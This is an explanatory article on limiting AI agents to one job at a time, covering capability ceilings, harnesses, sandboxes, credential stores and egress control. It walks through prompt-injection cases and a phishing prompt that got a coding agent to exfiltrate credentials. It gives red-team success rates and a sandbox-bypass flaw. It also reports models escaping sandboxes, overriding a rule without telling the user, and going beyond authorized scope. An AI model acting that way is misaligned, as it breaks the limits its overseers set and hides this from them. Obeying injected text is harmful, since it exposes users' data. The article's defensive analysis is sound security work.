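# Per-job scoping of AI agents: playbooks, connectors, budgets and paused runs

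## What a job is and what its limits cover

Per-job scoping limits what an AI agent can do inside an organization. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Companies now connect agents to accounting ledgers, mailboxes and customer records, where a wrong action can cost money or expose private data. Under per-job scoping, an agent gets access to these systems only for one job at a time. A job is a defined piece of work with its own limits on instructions, systems, people, spending and time. These limits together are the job's scope. A run is one execution of the job, from start to finish.

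Suppose a finance team wants help with customers who pay late (the job and its figures are invented). Every weekday night, a run reads the team's overdue invoices and emails reminders to the addresses on file. It also proposes credit notes (documents that reduce what a customer owes) of up to $500 each, which a person must approve. Each run may spend up to $12, and the team's runs together may spend up to $300 a month. A run that pauses for a person may wait up to 72 hours.

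### How an agent acts and what can go wrong

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for people "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The model produces only text. It receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request to use one. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, either carries out the request or refuses it. It carries out requests through a connector, the software link to another system such as a mailbox or an accounting ledger. The harness returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request.

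In the example job, the model might first request the overdue invoices. The accounting connector returns, say, nine of them, with any comments customers have left. The model then requests an email to the first customer. The harness compares the address with the one on file, and the mail connector sends the message. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the tool call as the point when a system must decide whose authority the agent is using, and for what. They consider the model's choice of tool only an input to that decision.

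Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, sorts the dangers into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. Misuse includes carelessness, as when a clerk in a hurry tells the agent to skip a check. A model can also make mistakes on its own, such as reading a paid invoice as unpaid and chasing a customer who owes nothing. More capable models make fewer such mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to block, and Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. An outside attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing text in something the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker could add a comment to an invoice instructing the agent to email the customer list to a new address.

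Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while wider access has raised the possible damage. One of the company's internal exercises shows why the possible damage needs its own limit. In February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt included routine setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and post them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The legitimate user had typed the instruction, so the model-level defenses had nothing anomalous to detect.

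Twenty-five attempts with one prompt cannot establish a general failure rate, but they show that a failure can pass every check on intent, leaving the environment as the only protection. A file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach, and egress control, a rule at the network boundary that limits where outgoing traffic may go, could have stopped the upload. Such limits work the same way for all three dangers, because a run that cannot reach payroll records cannot leak them, whether a careless clerk, a confused model or an attacker started it. A prohibition in the prompt offers no such assurance, since later text can lead the model to ignore it. Limits on access do not prevent misuse of the access a run still has, however, so a run that may email customers can still email them something false.

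### The job as a unit of isolation

Per-job scoping limits the damage an agent can do by tying its permissions and money to one piece of work. Only the run that receives them can use them, and they end when the run does. In *The Agent Access Model*, an architecture that the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock similarly defines an agent as one task-scoped run, and counts a different task, a different triggering event or the next day's schedule as a new agent.

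An administrator could attach permissions to other units that company software already has. In some ordinary cases, each of these leads to an over-grant, a permission that the run does not need.

A role is a set of permissions for a function, such as accounts clerk. Surapani and colleagues object that a "support assistant" role spans permissions that ought to vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. In the example job, a reminder run that held the accounts clerk's role could change customers' addresses, because clerks are allowed to correct them when customers move. An injected comment could then make the agent change an address and send mail to the new one, and the rule that mail goes only to addresses on file would not prevent it.

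An agent's identity is the lasting account it signs in with. Logs must include it to show who acted. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token proves only that a request comes from a known program, not that the request fits the current task. If a finance team's agent sends reminders at night and pays suppliers in the morning under one account, every reminder run also has permission to pay suppliers. Silverlock notes that service accounts, which companies designed for long-lived programs such as payroll systems, often have long-lived keys and broad scopes, so the credentials remain valid after the work is done.

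A chat session lasts as long as the conversation, which can move from one task to another. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and then to summarize the same issue. The agent needs write access to a single comment box for the first task and only read access for the second. If permissions lasted for the whole session, the agent could still write in the box while reading the issue, which may contain text from strangers.

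A workspace lasts longer than a conversation. In Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace*, one durable store holds an employee's conversation, tasks, schedules and consent decisions, and administrators assign tools by team. The design suits someone who returns to the same documents for weeks, but it is a loose limit on one piece of work. If an analyst consents to mailbox access for a report in March and the workspace keeps that consent, a scheduled task in June could still have access to the mailbox.

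A customer tenant is one company's share of a software service that many companies use. Other companies' users can't see the records in it, but the tenant doesn't separate the company's own invoices from its payroll. A run that sends invoice reminders could therefore read every employee's salary if it had access to the whole tenant.

Companies still need roles to help decide who may start a job, identities to name the actor in the log, and a tenant boundary around everything else. The job adds a tighter limit inside these, and early tests suggest that this limit need not stop useful work. In one controlled scenario, *AGENTCAP* (2026) issued four capabilities instead of all eight and still authorized every legitimate action.

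### The fields of a scope

A company writes the limits once, in a reviewed job template that applies to every run. Silverlock's reason is that the number of policies then depends on how many distinct tasks there are, not how many times they run. The example job runs about 260 times a year and needs one template.

| Field | What it fixes | Example job (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook version | The written procedure, sometimes with code, that the agent loads | One reviewed version of the overdue-invoice playbook |
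| Connectors and operations | The systems within reach and the permitted actions in each | Accounting ledger: read overdue invoices and addresses on file, propose credit notes of up to $500. Mail: send reminders to those addresses |
| People served | The people for whom the run works and those who may receive its output | The finance team; late customers receive reminders only |
| Budget | What the run may spend, and any total across runs | $12 a run; $300 a month for the team |
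| Lifetime | When the run may start, and how long it may last or wait | One run each weekday night; at most 72 hours paused |
| Approval rules | The actions that need a person's consent | Every credit note needs approval; reminders do not |

The row for connectors and operations has to specify more than which tools the job may use. Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary permission such as "email.send" does not encode the recipient, the content or the task. They define least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, which object, recipient or amount the call names, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. For the reminder job, the recipient matters most. If the run could email anyone, an attacker could use an injected comment to make it send the whole customer list outside the company. Restricting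 the run to addresses on file would leave an attacker able to do far less, provided the run cannot edit those addresses.

The row for people served is simple here because one team owns the job. Agents that serve several people with different permissions are harder to scope, because an answer may draw on records that only some of them are allowed to see.

The $12 in the budget row limits what the run itself consumes, not the value of the credit notes it proposes. Forty proposals at $500 each would total $20,000 and still be within the scope as written, leaving the approver's attention as the only safeguard. *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this gap by giving each session six ceilings, on compute cost, delegation depth, cumulative damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity and combinations across domains. A finance team worried about the total could add a nightly maximum for credit notes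 to its template.

Spending rarely reaches the $300 monthly limit, because no month has more than 23 weekdays and 23 runs at $12 cost $276. The limit matters mainly when people start extra runs by hand.

### The capability ceiling

A template lists what a job may do, but it cannot confer authority that nobody involved holds. The Agent Access Model settles the actual permissions at dispatch, the moment when a run starts. An access engine outside the model takes the template's grants and keeps only those that the person who starts the job also holds and that the agent service also holds. It then applies the policies of the resource owners, the people responsible for each system, and of the tenant. What remains is the capability ceiling, the most that the run may ever do. In set notation:

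C = T ∩ P ∩ S ∩ R ∩ N

Here, T is what the template grants, P is what the person may do, S is what the agent service may do, R is what the resource owners permit, and N is what the tenant permits.

In the example job, "invoices" and "addresses" mean reading those records, "remind" means emailing a reminder to an address on file, and "credit" means proposing a credit note. A scheduler starts the run on the finance manager's standing authority.

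- T = {invoices, addresses, remind, credit}
- P = {invoices, addresses, remind, credit, payroll, pay suppliers}
- S = {invoices, addresses, remind, credit, calendar, pay suppliers}
- T ∩ P ∩ S = {invoices, addresses, remind, credit}

The run may not pay suppliers, even though the manager and the agent service both may, because the template omits that permission. For amounts, the lowest limit applies. If the manager may propose credit notes of up to $2,000, the service up to $1,000 and the template up to $500, the run's limit is $500. Policies can restrict the run further. If the owner of the accounting ledger withholds disputed invoices from every agent, "invoices" covers only undisputed ones. If the tenant forbids attachments on automated mail, "remind" covers only messages without attachments.

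Suppose a new clerk starts the same job by hand. The clerk may read invoices and addresses and send reminders, but may not propose credit notes. This removes "credit" from P, and therefore from the ceiling, though the run can still do most of its work. If the team needed the credit notes that night, this would be an under-grant, meaning that the run lacks a permission it needs. The remedy is for someone who may propose credit notes to start the job. Adding "payroll" to the template would similarly fail to give the run that permission, because the agent service does not hold it.

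*Agent libOS* (2026) reaches the same rule from operating system design. In that design, a task's narrow ceiling limits even a broad, reusable capability, and a permissive task description cannot create authority over a resource. The rule limits the harm from a careless template when the person's authority is narrow, and from a powerful person when the template is narrow. If every input is too broad, the intersection is also too broad.

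During the run, the ceiling can fall but never rise. Silverlock illustrates this with a nightly finance task that collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two accounting ledgers and posts a summary to a fixed channel. The original ceiling also allows the run to open a support case with the processor. After the run fetches the confidential report, the system withdraws the support operation before releasing the report to the model. One ledger contains an injected memo with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the harness refuses the agent's attempt to do so. The original ceiling allowed this action, so a ceiling fixed at dispatch would not have stopped it.

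Other researchers think a limit set for the whole task is too loose from the start. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) distinguishes a standing policy, such as a cap of $500 per transaction, from authorization for a specific task, and holds that the agent must do exactly what the user asked, not just stay within the cap. The reminder job has this weakness because its limit allows mail to any customer with an address on file, even on a night when only nine of them are late.

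Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, go further and tie permission to the current intent. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result as an issue in a named software repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the tables but must not supply the repository's name, because hidden text could put an attacker's repository there. Their system, IntentCap, issues a short-lived lease for each action, and a fixed program checks that every field of the lease comes from the one source allowed to fill it. When they removed the distinction between sources, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events it should have denied. The test replayed recorded events, and the effect on attacks from start to finish has not been measured.

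Leases of this kind can only narrow the authority above them, so they fit within a job's limits. Jobs are still easier to govern, since a finance manager can review one template but could not review thousands of leases.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem is as old as shared computers. The history *Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966, in a plan for a machine that ran many programs at once. A capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies which actions a program may perform on it. Processes working together on one problem share one list of capabilities, which determines what they can access. The plan also gives each paying user an allotment of resources, and the supervising program intervenes when the user exceeds it. Together, the shared list of permissions and the resource limit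 already come close to a job with a scope.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. It also contains the standard wording of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges "necessary to complete the job" (page reprinted in Levchenko's 2017 university lecture slides, *Principles*). The principle's first stated purpose is to limit damage from accident or error, which suits agents well because many of their failures involve no attacker. A companion principle denies access by default, so a design oversight tends to cause a refusal that somebody notices.

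*Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) proposes permissions that expire. Thomas and Sandhu write that conventional access control treats a permission as a combination of a subject, an object and an action, formally P ⊆ S × O × A. A subject that holds the permission can use it any number of times, regardless of the state of the work. Such permissions "will probably remain 'on' long after the workflow tasks have terminated". Thomas and Sandhu therefore extend the formula to P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS, where U stands for usage and validity counts and AS for the authorization step, the computer's equivalent of a signature on a form. Each use lowers the count, and the permission switches off when it reaches the limit.

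An authorization step in their model can be dormant, invoked, valid, invalid or on hold. While a step is on hold, its permissions exist but nobody can use them. The hold is a precursor of the paused run, which has stopped with its state saved while it waits for an approval, more budget or other input.

The older work could assume a known workflow. For a purchase order, someone had laid out the steps before the first clerk signed one. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this assumption fails for agents because no developer has written the program in advance. Permissions therefore can't be worked out from fixed code, and the only starting point is a request in ordinary language that may change. A job template restores part of the missing structure because someone has to decide which systems and operations the agent can use before it starts choosing its steps. Templates work best for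 repeated work such as reminders, and less well for new kinds of requests.

Guidance that followed an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 gives the same advice for agents. It advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity, and companies that deploy agents to require explicit authorization for anything outside that scope. The guidance describes least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing agents, though not yet as enforceable regulation. This agreement is evidence that developers and governments accept the practice, but it doesn't show how many incidents the practice prevents.

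### Hard cases

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. It belongs to the same run and is subject to the same limits. Surapani and colleagues describe what happens when an agent delegates work without passing on the limits. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

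*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out rules that would prevent this. A child's permissions, scope, budget and end time cannot exceed its parent's, and the combined budgets of children working at the same time cannot exceed what the parent has left. If the reminder run has spent $7 of its $12, two sub-agents may receive $3 and $2, but not $5 each. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent that summarizes confidential contracts may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send output to the user and to internal systems. It can create a formatting sub-agent that may only transform and transmit, and only to the user. An attempt to add an outside web address to the sub-agent's destinations fails before the sub-agent receives any work.

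*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that if every handover can only remove capabilities and add conditions, no chain of handovers, however long, permits an effect outside the original grant. The proof assumes that an enforcement point checks every handover, so it does not cover the invoice case, where one step went unchecked. In *Bounded Agents*, the surrounding infrastructure likewise computes each narrower scope, and the agent has no say in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that launched them, so a stop signal has to reach them as well.

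The nightly repeat is one job with many runs. Each run recomputes its ceiling, so if the finance manager loses the right to approve credit notes on Tuesday morning, the change takes effect that night. Runs can overlap, because a run that pauses for an approval on Monday may still be waiting when Tuesday's and Wednesday's runs begin. Each of the three then has its own ceiling and its own $12 budget, and they share only the monthly $300.

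Information may pass from one night's run to the next, and it can be dangerous in itself. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in a scheduled agent's state reloads every time the agent starts. In Silverlock's model, the dispatcher therefore examines restored memory before enabling credentials, tools or outgoing traffic. If it cannot classify the memory, the run starts with restrictions or does not start.

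Suppose the reminder run finds a bankrupt customer, and the company has a separate job for preparing claims for its lawyers. A sub-agent can do the work if it fits within what remains of the run's ceiling and budget. If the work needs even one more system or recipient than the ceiling allows, it is another job, with its own template and ceiling. The reminder run may request that job but cannot pass its own authority to it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority in such a case.

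Records passed from one job to another need their own rule. Silverlock lets protected data enter the second job only as a declared input, classified at least as strictly as its source unless an authorized step lowers the classification. Without this rule, a run that lost the ability to send mail after reading confidential records could start a new job that can still send mail and pass it the records.

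The last case is a request that grows partway through a run. The run proposes a credit note of $500, and the approver replies that $650 would be fairer. In the Agent Access Model, the approver cannot grant this within the run, because an approval only releases an action that is already inside the ceiling. Anything larger needs a newly authorized task. Such strictness has a drawback. Christodorescu and colleagues note that starting again with an empty context is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. They leave open how a policy could safely change while untrusted text is still in the context. The Singapore guidance is more permissive. It provides for the scope to change as the task evolves, but requires explicit authorization before any wider access.

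The disagreement is about how far one can trust an approval given during a run that has already read outsiders' text. The approver may see little more than the agent's own account of why $650 is fair, and a customer's comment may have shaped that account. For the reminder job the strict rule seems better, because it only requires someone to enter a single credit note by hand. The rule is much more disruptive in open-ended research, where each restart discards hours of reading. If the finance team sees the $650 case every week, it has reason to change the template. Silverlock would apply that change to future runs and leave the current one under its old ceiling.

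## Enforcing limits outside the model

If even one breach of a limit would be unacceptable, software outside the model has to enforce that limit. An instruction in the prompt only makes a breach less likely, because a model's behavior is probabilistic and the text it reads can steer it. For example, the finance team's prompt could tell the agent to email only addresses on file, propose no credit note above $500 and stop after spending $12. The agent would comply on most nights, but it would still be able to break any of these limits.

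### Why an instruction is not a boundary

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that its security guarantees depend on. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that in conventional systems these parts are hardware and operating system code that behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there runs as a program, which is useful protection only because it works every time. A language model samples its output, so the same prompt can produce different results. If it refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Turning off random sampling would make the model repeatable but not safe, because attackers can still vary the wording of a request. Search techniques can efficiently find harmless-looking wordings that get past the model. Engineers can prove that some ordinary programs will always enforce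 a rule, but nobody can prove this for a language model.

Models have to be open to steering to do their work. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. If a user asks for a summary of a software issue, the agent may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarize both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with web pages that load outside scripts. A browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script can reach. An agent seldom has reliable information about who wrote a passage in its context, and nothing comparable restricts what the passage can influence. In the reminder job, a comment asking for mail to go to a new accounts department might come from a customer who has moved offices or from a thief. A model that ignored all such comments would also miss the genuine ones. Silverlock still uses the prompt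 to express what the company wants, but not to enforce it, because a model can be talked out of following its prompt.

A model can also get around a rule with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version of the model that used a command-line tool to fetch a web page although its instructions ruled this out. The model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued that it did not apply, and did not tell the user. A network rule blocking the page would have prevented the fetch regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

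### How well models resist attack

Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection, but some attacks still succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with 100 attempts got past that model 63% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports a success rate of 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. Claude models then did so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that Anthropic retired it. The figures for Opus 5 come from a newer benchmark of 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked across several models.

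| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 (newer benchmark) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI (newer benchmark) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and they show that resistance depends heavily on which model a company uses. Resistance also depends on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher rates for attacks that come through tools and outside content, which is where an agent encounters them.

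The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the strongest case for optimism. Anthropic placed attacks in 129 browser environments and allowed ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded. With the company's strongest safeguards, none did. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The safeguards include a separate classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the zero is a result for the model and its external checks combined.

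The coding results are less comforting. An automated attacker, trained against earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. For a job that runs every night, the chance that some attempt succeeds matters more than the rate per attempt. Suppose, as an illustration, that a hostile customer leaves one comment for each of the reminder job's 260 runs a year, and that each comment has a 0.2% chance of working. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in the year would be

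1 − (1 − 0.002)^260 ≈ 0.41

The real chance would probably be well below 41%. By the same formula, at least one of 15 attempts should succeed 3.0% of the time, but Anthropic measured 2.0%, so the attempts are not independent. The benchmark also uses attacks known to be strong, while a real attacker seldom knows the details of the target system. Each real attempt also gives the company another chance to notice. But a simple check on recipients is still worth adding if it can remove even a 4% yearly chance of losing the customer list.

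Injection tests don't cover instructions that arrive through the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker's prompt arrived this way and worked in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the credentials. The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise because staff shared it on Slack, a workplace messaging service that some internal agents read. Someone pointed this out, and the team added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

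A model that resists outsiders may still go beyond its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives models a difficult or impossible task and checks whether they exceed its intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's own simulations. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. A score of 0% on one test of overreach evidently does not carry over to another, so a company has little reason to expect it to hold for its own job.

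Later releases also had mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported injection evaluation, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

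Better resistance in the model lowers the risk of every job, but it is a poor reason to let the model choose recipients. An ordinary program can easily compare an address with a file, and it does so the same way every time. Some other limits have to rely on the model's resistance, because no fixed program can judge whether a polite reminder contains a false statement.

### Restraint learned in training

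Developers can also train a model to use less authority in the first place. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, having wide effects and leaving lasting changes. The run's score on each, z, is the highest that any of its actions reached. Each task also has a reviewed allowance, z_req, for the authority that is enough to complete it. The excess is

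Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

calculated separately for each kind. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, reading the report is within the allowance and editing a file is excess. Training rewards finished tasks and penalizes excess. It also penalizes attempts that the environment blocks, since a blocked attempt still shows what the model tried to do.

Tu and Tu trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 synthetic tasks. On 500 other tasks, the share of episodes with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share that were both safe and successful rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The model also finished more tasks, so the improvement did not come from doing less. However, these figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run reached 97.63% safe success, while the other two reached about 86%.

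The training also transferred poorly at first. ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark, tests whether an agent picks a more powerful tool than it needs, for example after a weaker tool fails temporarily. The trained model did so in 45.0% of scenarios and the untrained one in 45.2%. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them styled after the benchmark, which cut the rate from 45.04% to 38.05%. A model that still picks the stronger tool in more than a third of scenarios needs external limits, and Tu and Tu conclude that such training does not replace permission gates or sandboxing. The training can make the gates less disruptive, though, because the harness has fewer requests to refuse.

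### The harness

The harness can interpret a request more fully than any other enforcement point. It can distinguish a read from an update and compare the recipient, record or amount with the scope. Under default deny, it carries out only the calls that the scope names. If the vendor of the accounting software adds a function that shares invoices through a public link, the harness blocks that function until someone adds it to the template, whereas a harness with a list of forbidden operations would allow it until someone added it to the list.

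The harness may depend on a separate policy service for the current limits. A harness that fails closed refuses the action when the service doesn't answer, so if the service is down on Tuesday night, the reminders go out on Wednesday. Failing open would let the agent work all night without limits, and anyone able to crash the service could remove them.

The harness must execute the same request that it checked. Suppose the harness approves a reminder because the customer's address matches the one on file, and the mail connector looks the address up again when it sends the message. If someone edits the record in between, the message goes to an address that nobody checked. Silverlock's remedy is to build the complete request, including the recipient and every other argument that affects its reach, and freeze it. The access engine authorizes that frozen request, and the connector executes it.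 Cryptographic proof of who sent a request does not solve this problem by itself. Silverlock notes that DPoP, a standard for such proofs, covers a request's method and web address but not its body, where the recipient may be. The same problem arises with files, because a symbolic link inside an authorized folder can point to a file outside it. Anthropic therefore warns that software must resolve the link before it validates the path.

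The harness can't enforce limits on actions that don't pass through it. If an agent can run its own code, that code can open a network connection without making a tool call. A remote connector may also pass a request on to systems that the harness can't monitor. Agents that operate a screen pose a different problem because the harness receives clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can do little to limit what the agent does with invoices. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a project called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce, which make the action identifiable again.

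A harness can fail through an ordinary bug or because it can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether the sandbox applies to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

### The credential store

A credential store keeps passwords, keys and tokens away from the model and supplies them only when a request needs them. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, part of a reference design for company agents, uses a proxy to rewrite the authorization header of outgoing requests. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, credentials stay in the keychain of the user's computer and never enter the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, so the code cannot leak them.

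The store can identify which program is requesting which credential, but it has little information about the purpose. If the harness lets through a reminder full of false claims, the store supplies the mail credential as usual. It also has no control over a key that an attacker supplies. The most serious failure occurs when the store is on the same machine as the agent, because anyone who takes over the machine may get the secrets too. NVIDIA therefore hosts the proxy outside the virtual machine for regulated companies. If credentials expire when the job ends, a stolen one is useful only until then.

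### Sandboxes and virtual machines

An agent that writes code will run programs that nobody has reviewed. A sandbox confines such a program, along with everything it starts, to certain files and connections. Anthropic uses a different sandbox design for each of three products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last only for the session. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, in an operating-system sandbox that allows reading, restricts writing to the workspace and blocks the network by default. Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user has chosen.

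Anthropic chose the strictest local boundary for the users least able to supervise the agent. A developer can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, but an office worker should not have to. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* bases the boundary on what the agent executes. It accepts a container for a model that only answers requests but requires at least a single-user virtual machine for an agent that runs arbitrary code. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that escapes one container can reach the others. The reminder job needs the accounting and mail connectors but not the ability to run code, and a company that withholds that ability removes most of the risk that calls for a virtual machine.

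A sandbox works at the level of files, processes and connections, with no information about what they mean to the business, so an agent can still ruin every document in a folder it is allowed to write to. Cowork reduces this danger by offering folders as read-only, or as writable without permission to delete. Connectors are a larger gap because they give the agent access to systems outside the virtual machine.

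Strict isolation can also make a product less reliable. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception. But any failure during the machine's startup left the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the machine and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on the code.

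Running an agent in a virtual machine also makes monitoring harder for the company's security team. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't inspect what runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. NVIDIA instead puts the detection software inside the virtual machine and collects separate events from outside it. The outside events matter because an attacker who controls the virtual machine's operating system could interfere with software running inside.

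### Egress control

Egress control applies to all traffic that the company forces through the network boundary, including traffic from programs that the agent starts, so it can stop connections that bypass the harness. It can usually identify a connection's destination, but it cannot identify the account, recipient or operation unless the protocol exposes them or the traffic ends at a trusted point that can read it.

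Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so the API's address was on its list of permitted destinations. An outside party reported a flaw in which hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account at that same address. The egress proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload, so the data left even though, according to Anthropic, the sandbox had "worked perfectly".

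Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on the list as a grant of capability, because allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function it can reach there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In the reminder job, allowing the mail provider's domain might let the agent send mail from any account at that provider, or use a function that forwards a whole mailbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw in its own system with a proxy that reads the traffic and passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

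Anthropic had built the proxy that failed, while the widely used hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines) and system filters worked. Software outside the model can therefore have faults too, and new software is more likely to have them. But the proxy's fault was in a specific place, and the repair blocks uploads with an outsider's key however the attacker words the instructions. Training a model to resist one wording does not ensure that it will resist another.

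Silverlock wants the harness and the network to fail independently where possible. The network's rules should still apply to a request that exploits a bug in the harness, and a mistake in those rules should not grant access to a tool. The two are not fully independent because both rely on the same record of what the run may do. If that record is unavailable, both must refuse requests.

### What survives a compromise

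NVIDIA analyzes its design by asking which controls remain as an attacker takes over more of the system. The baseline is a managed virtual machine with network rules and human review. The full design adds a runtime sandbox, a credential proxy and policies signed so that tampering can be detected.

| What the attacker controls | Controls left in the baseline | Controls left in the full design |
|---|---|---|
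| The agent's behavior, for example through prompt injection | Network allowlist; human review of writes; audit log | The baseline controls, plus default deny in the sandbox, the credential proxy and a policy check on every call |
| The agent's process, without administrator rights | Process limits; network allowlist | Sandbox limits on processes and system calls; the credential proxy still holds the secrets |
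| The virtual machine's whole operating system | Detection of unusual traffic; a kill switch; rebuilding the machine; revoking the user's sign-in; comparing events across machines | The baseline controls, plus signed policies, secrets held outside the machine and event records from outside it |
| The hypervisor or the system that manages it | None in this design; the infrastructure provider's controls apply | The same |

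An injected comment in the reminder job falls in the top row of the table, where nearly every control still works. Once the attacker controls the operating system, most of the baseline controls that still work detect the attack or clean up after it. The kill switch, for instance, stops the virtual machine and ends its session, but cannot recover data that has already left. The secrets are safe at that level only if the company has placed the proxy so that the compromised machine cannot reach them. NVIDIA based the table on reasoning about its own design, not on the results of attacks, so the table is more useful for deciding where to put a control than for estimating how often that control will work.

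### Asking a person about every step

A company could have a person approve each action instead of doing much of this work. Claude Code began that way, reading freely but needing permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have watched its general direction instead of its individual steps. Supervising an agent this way takes technical skill and steady attention, and becomes harder when several agents work at once.

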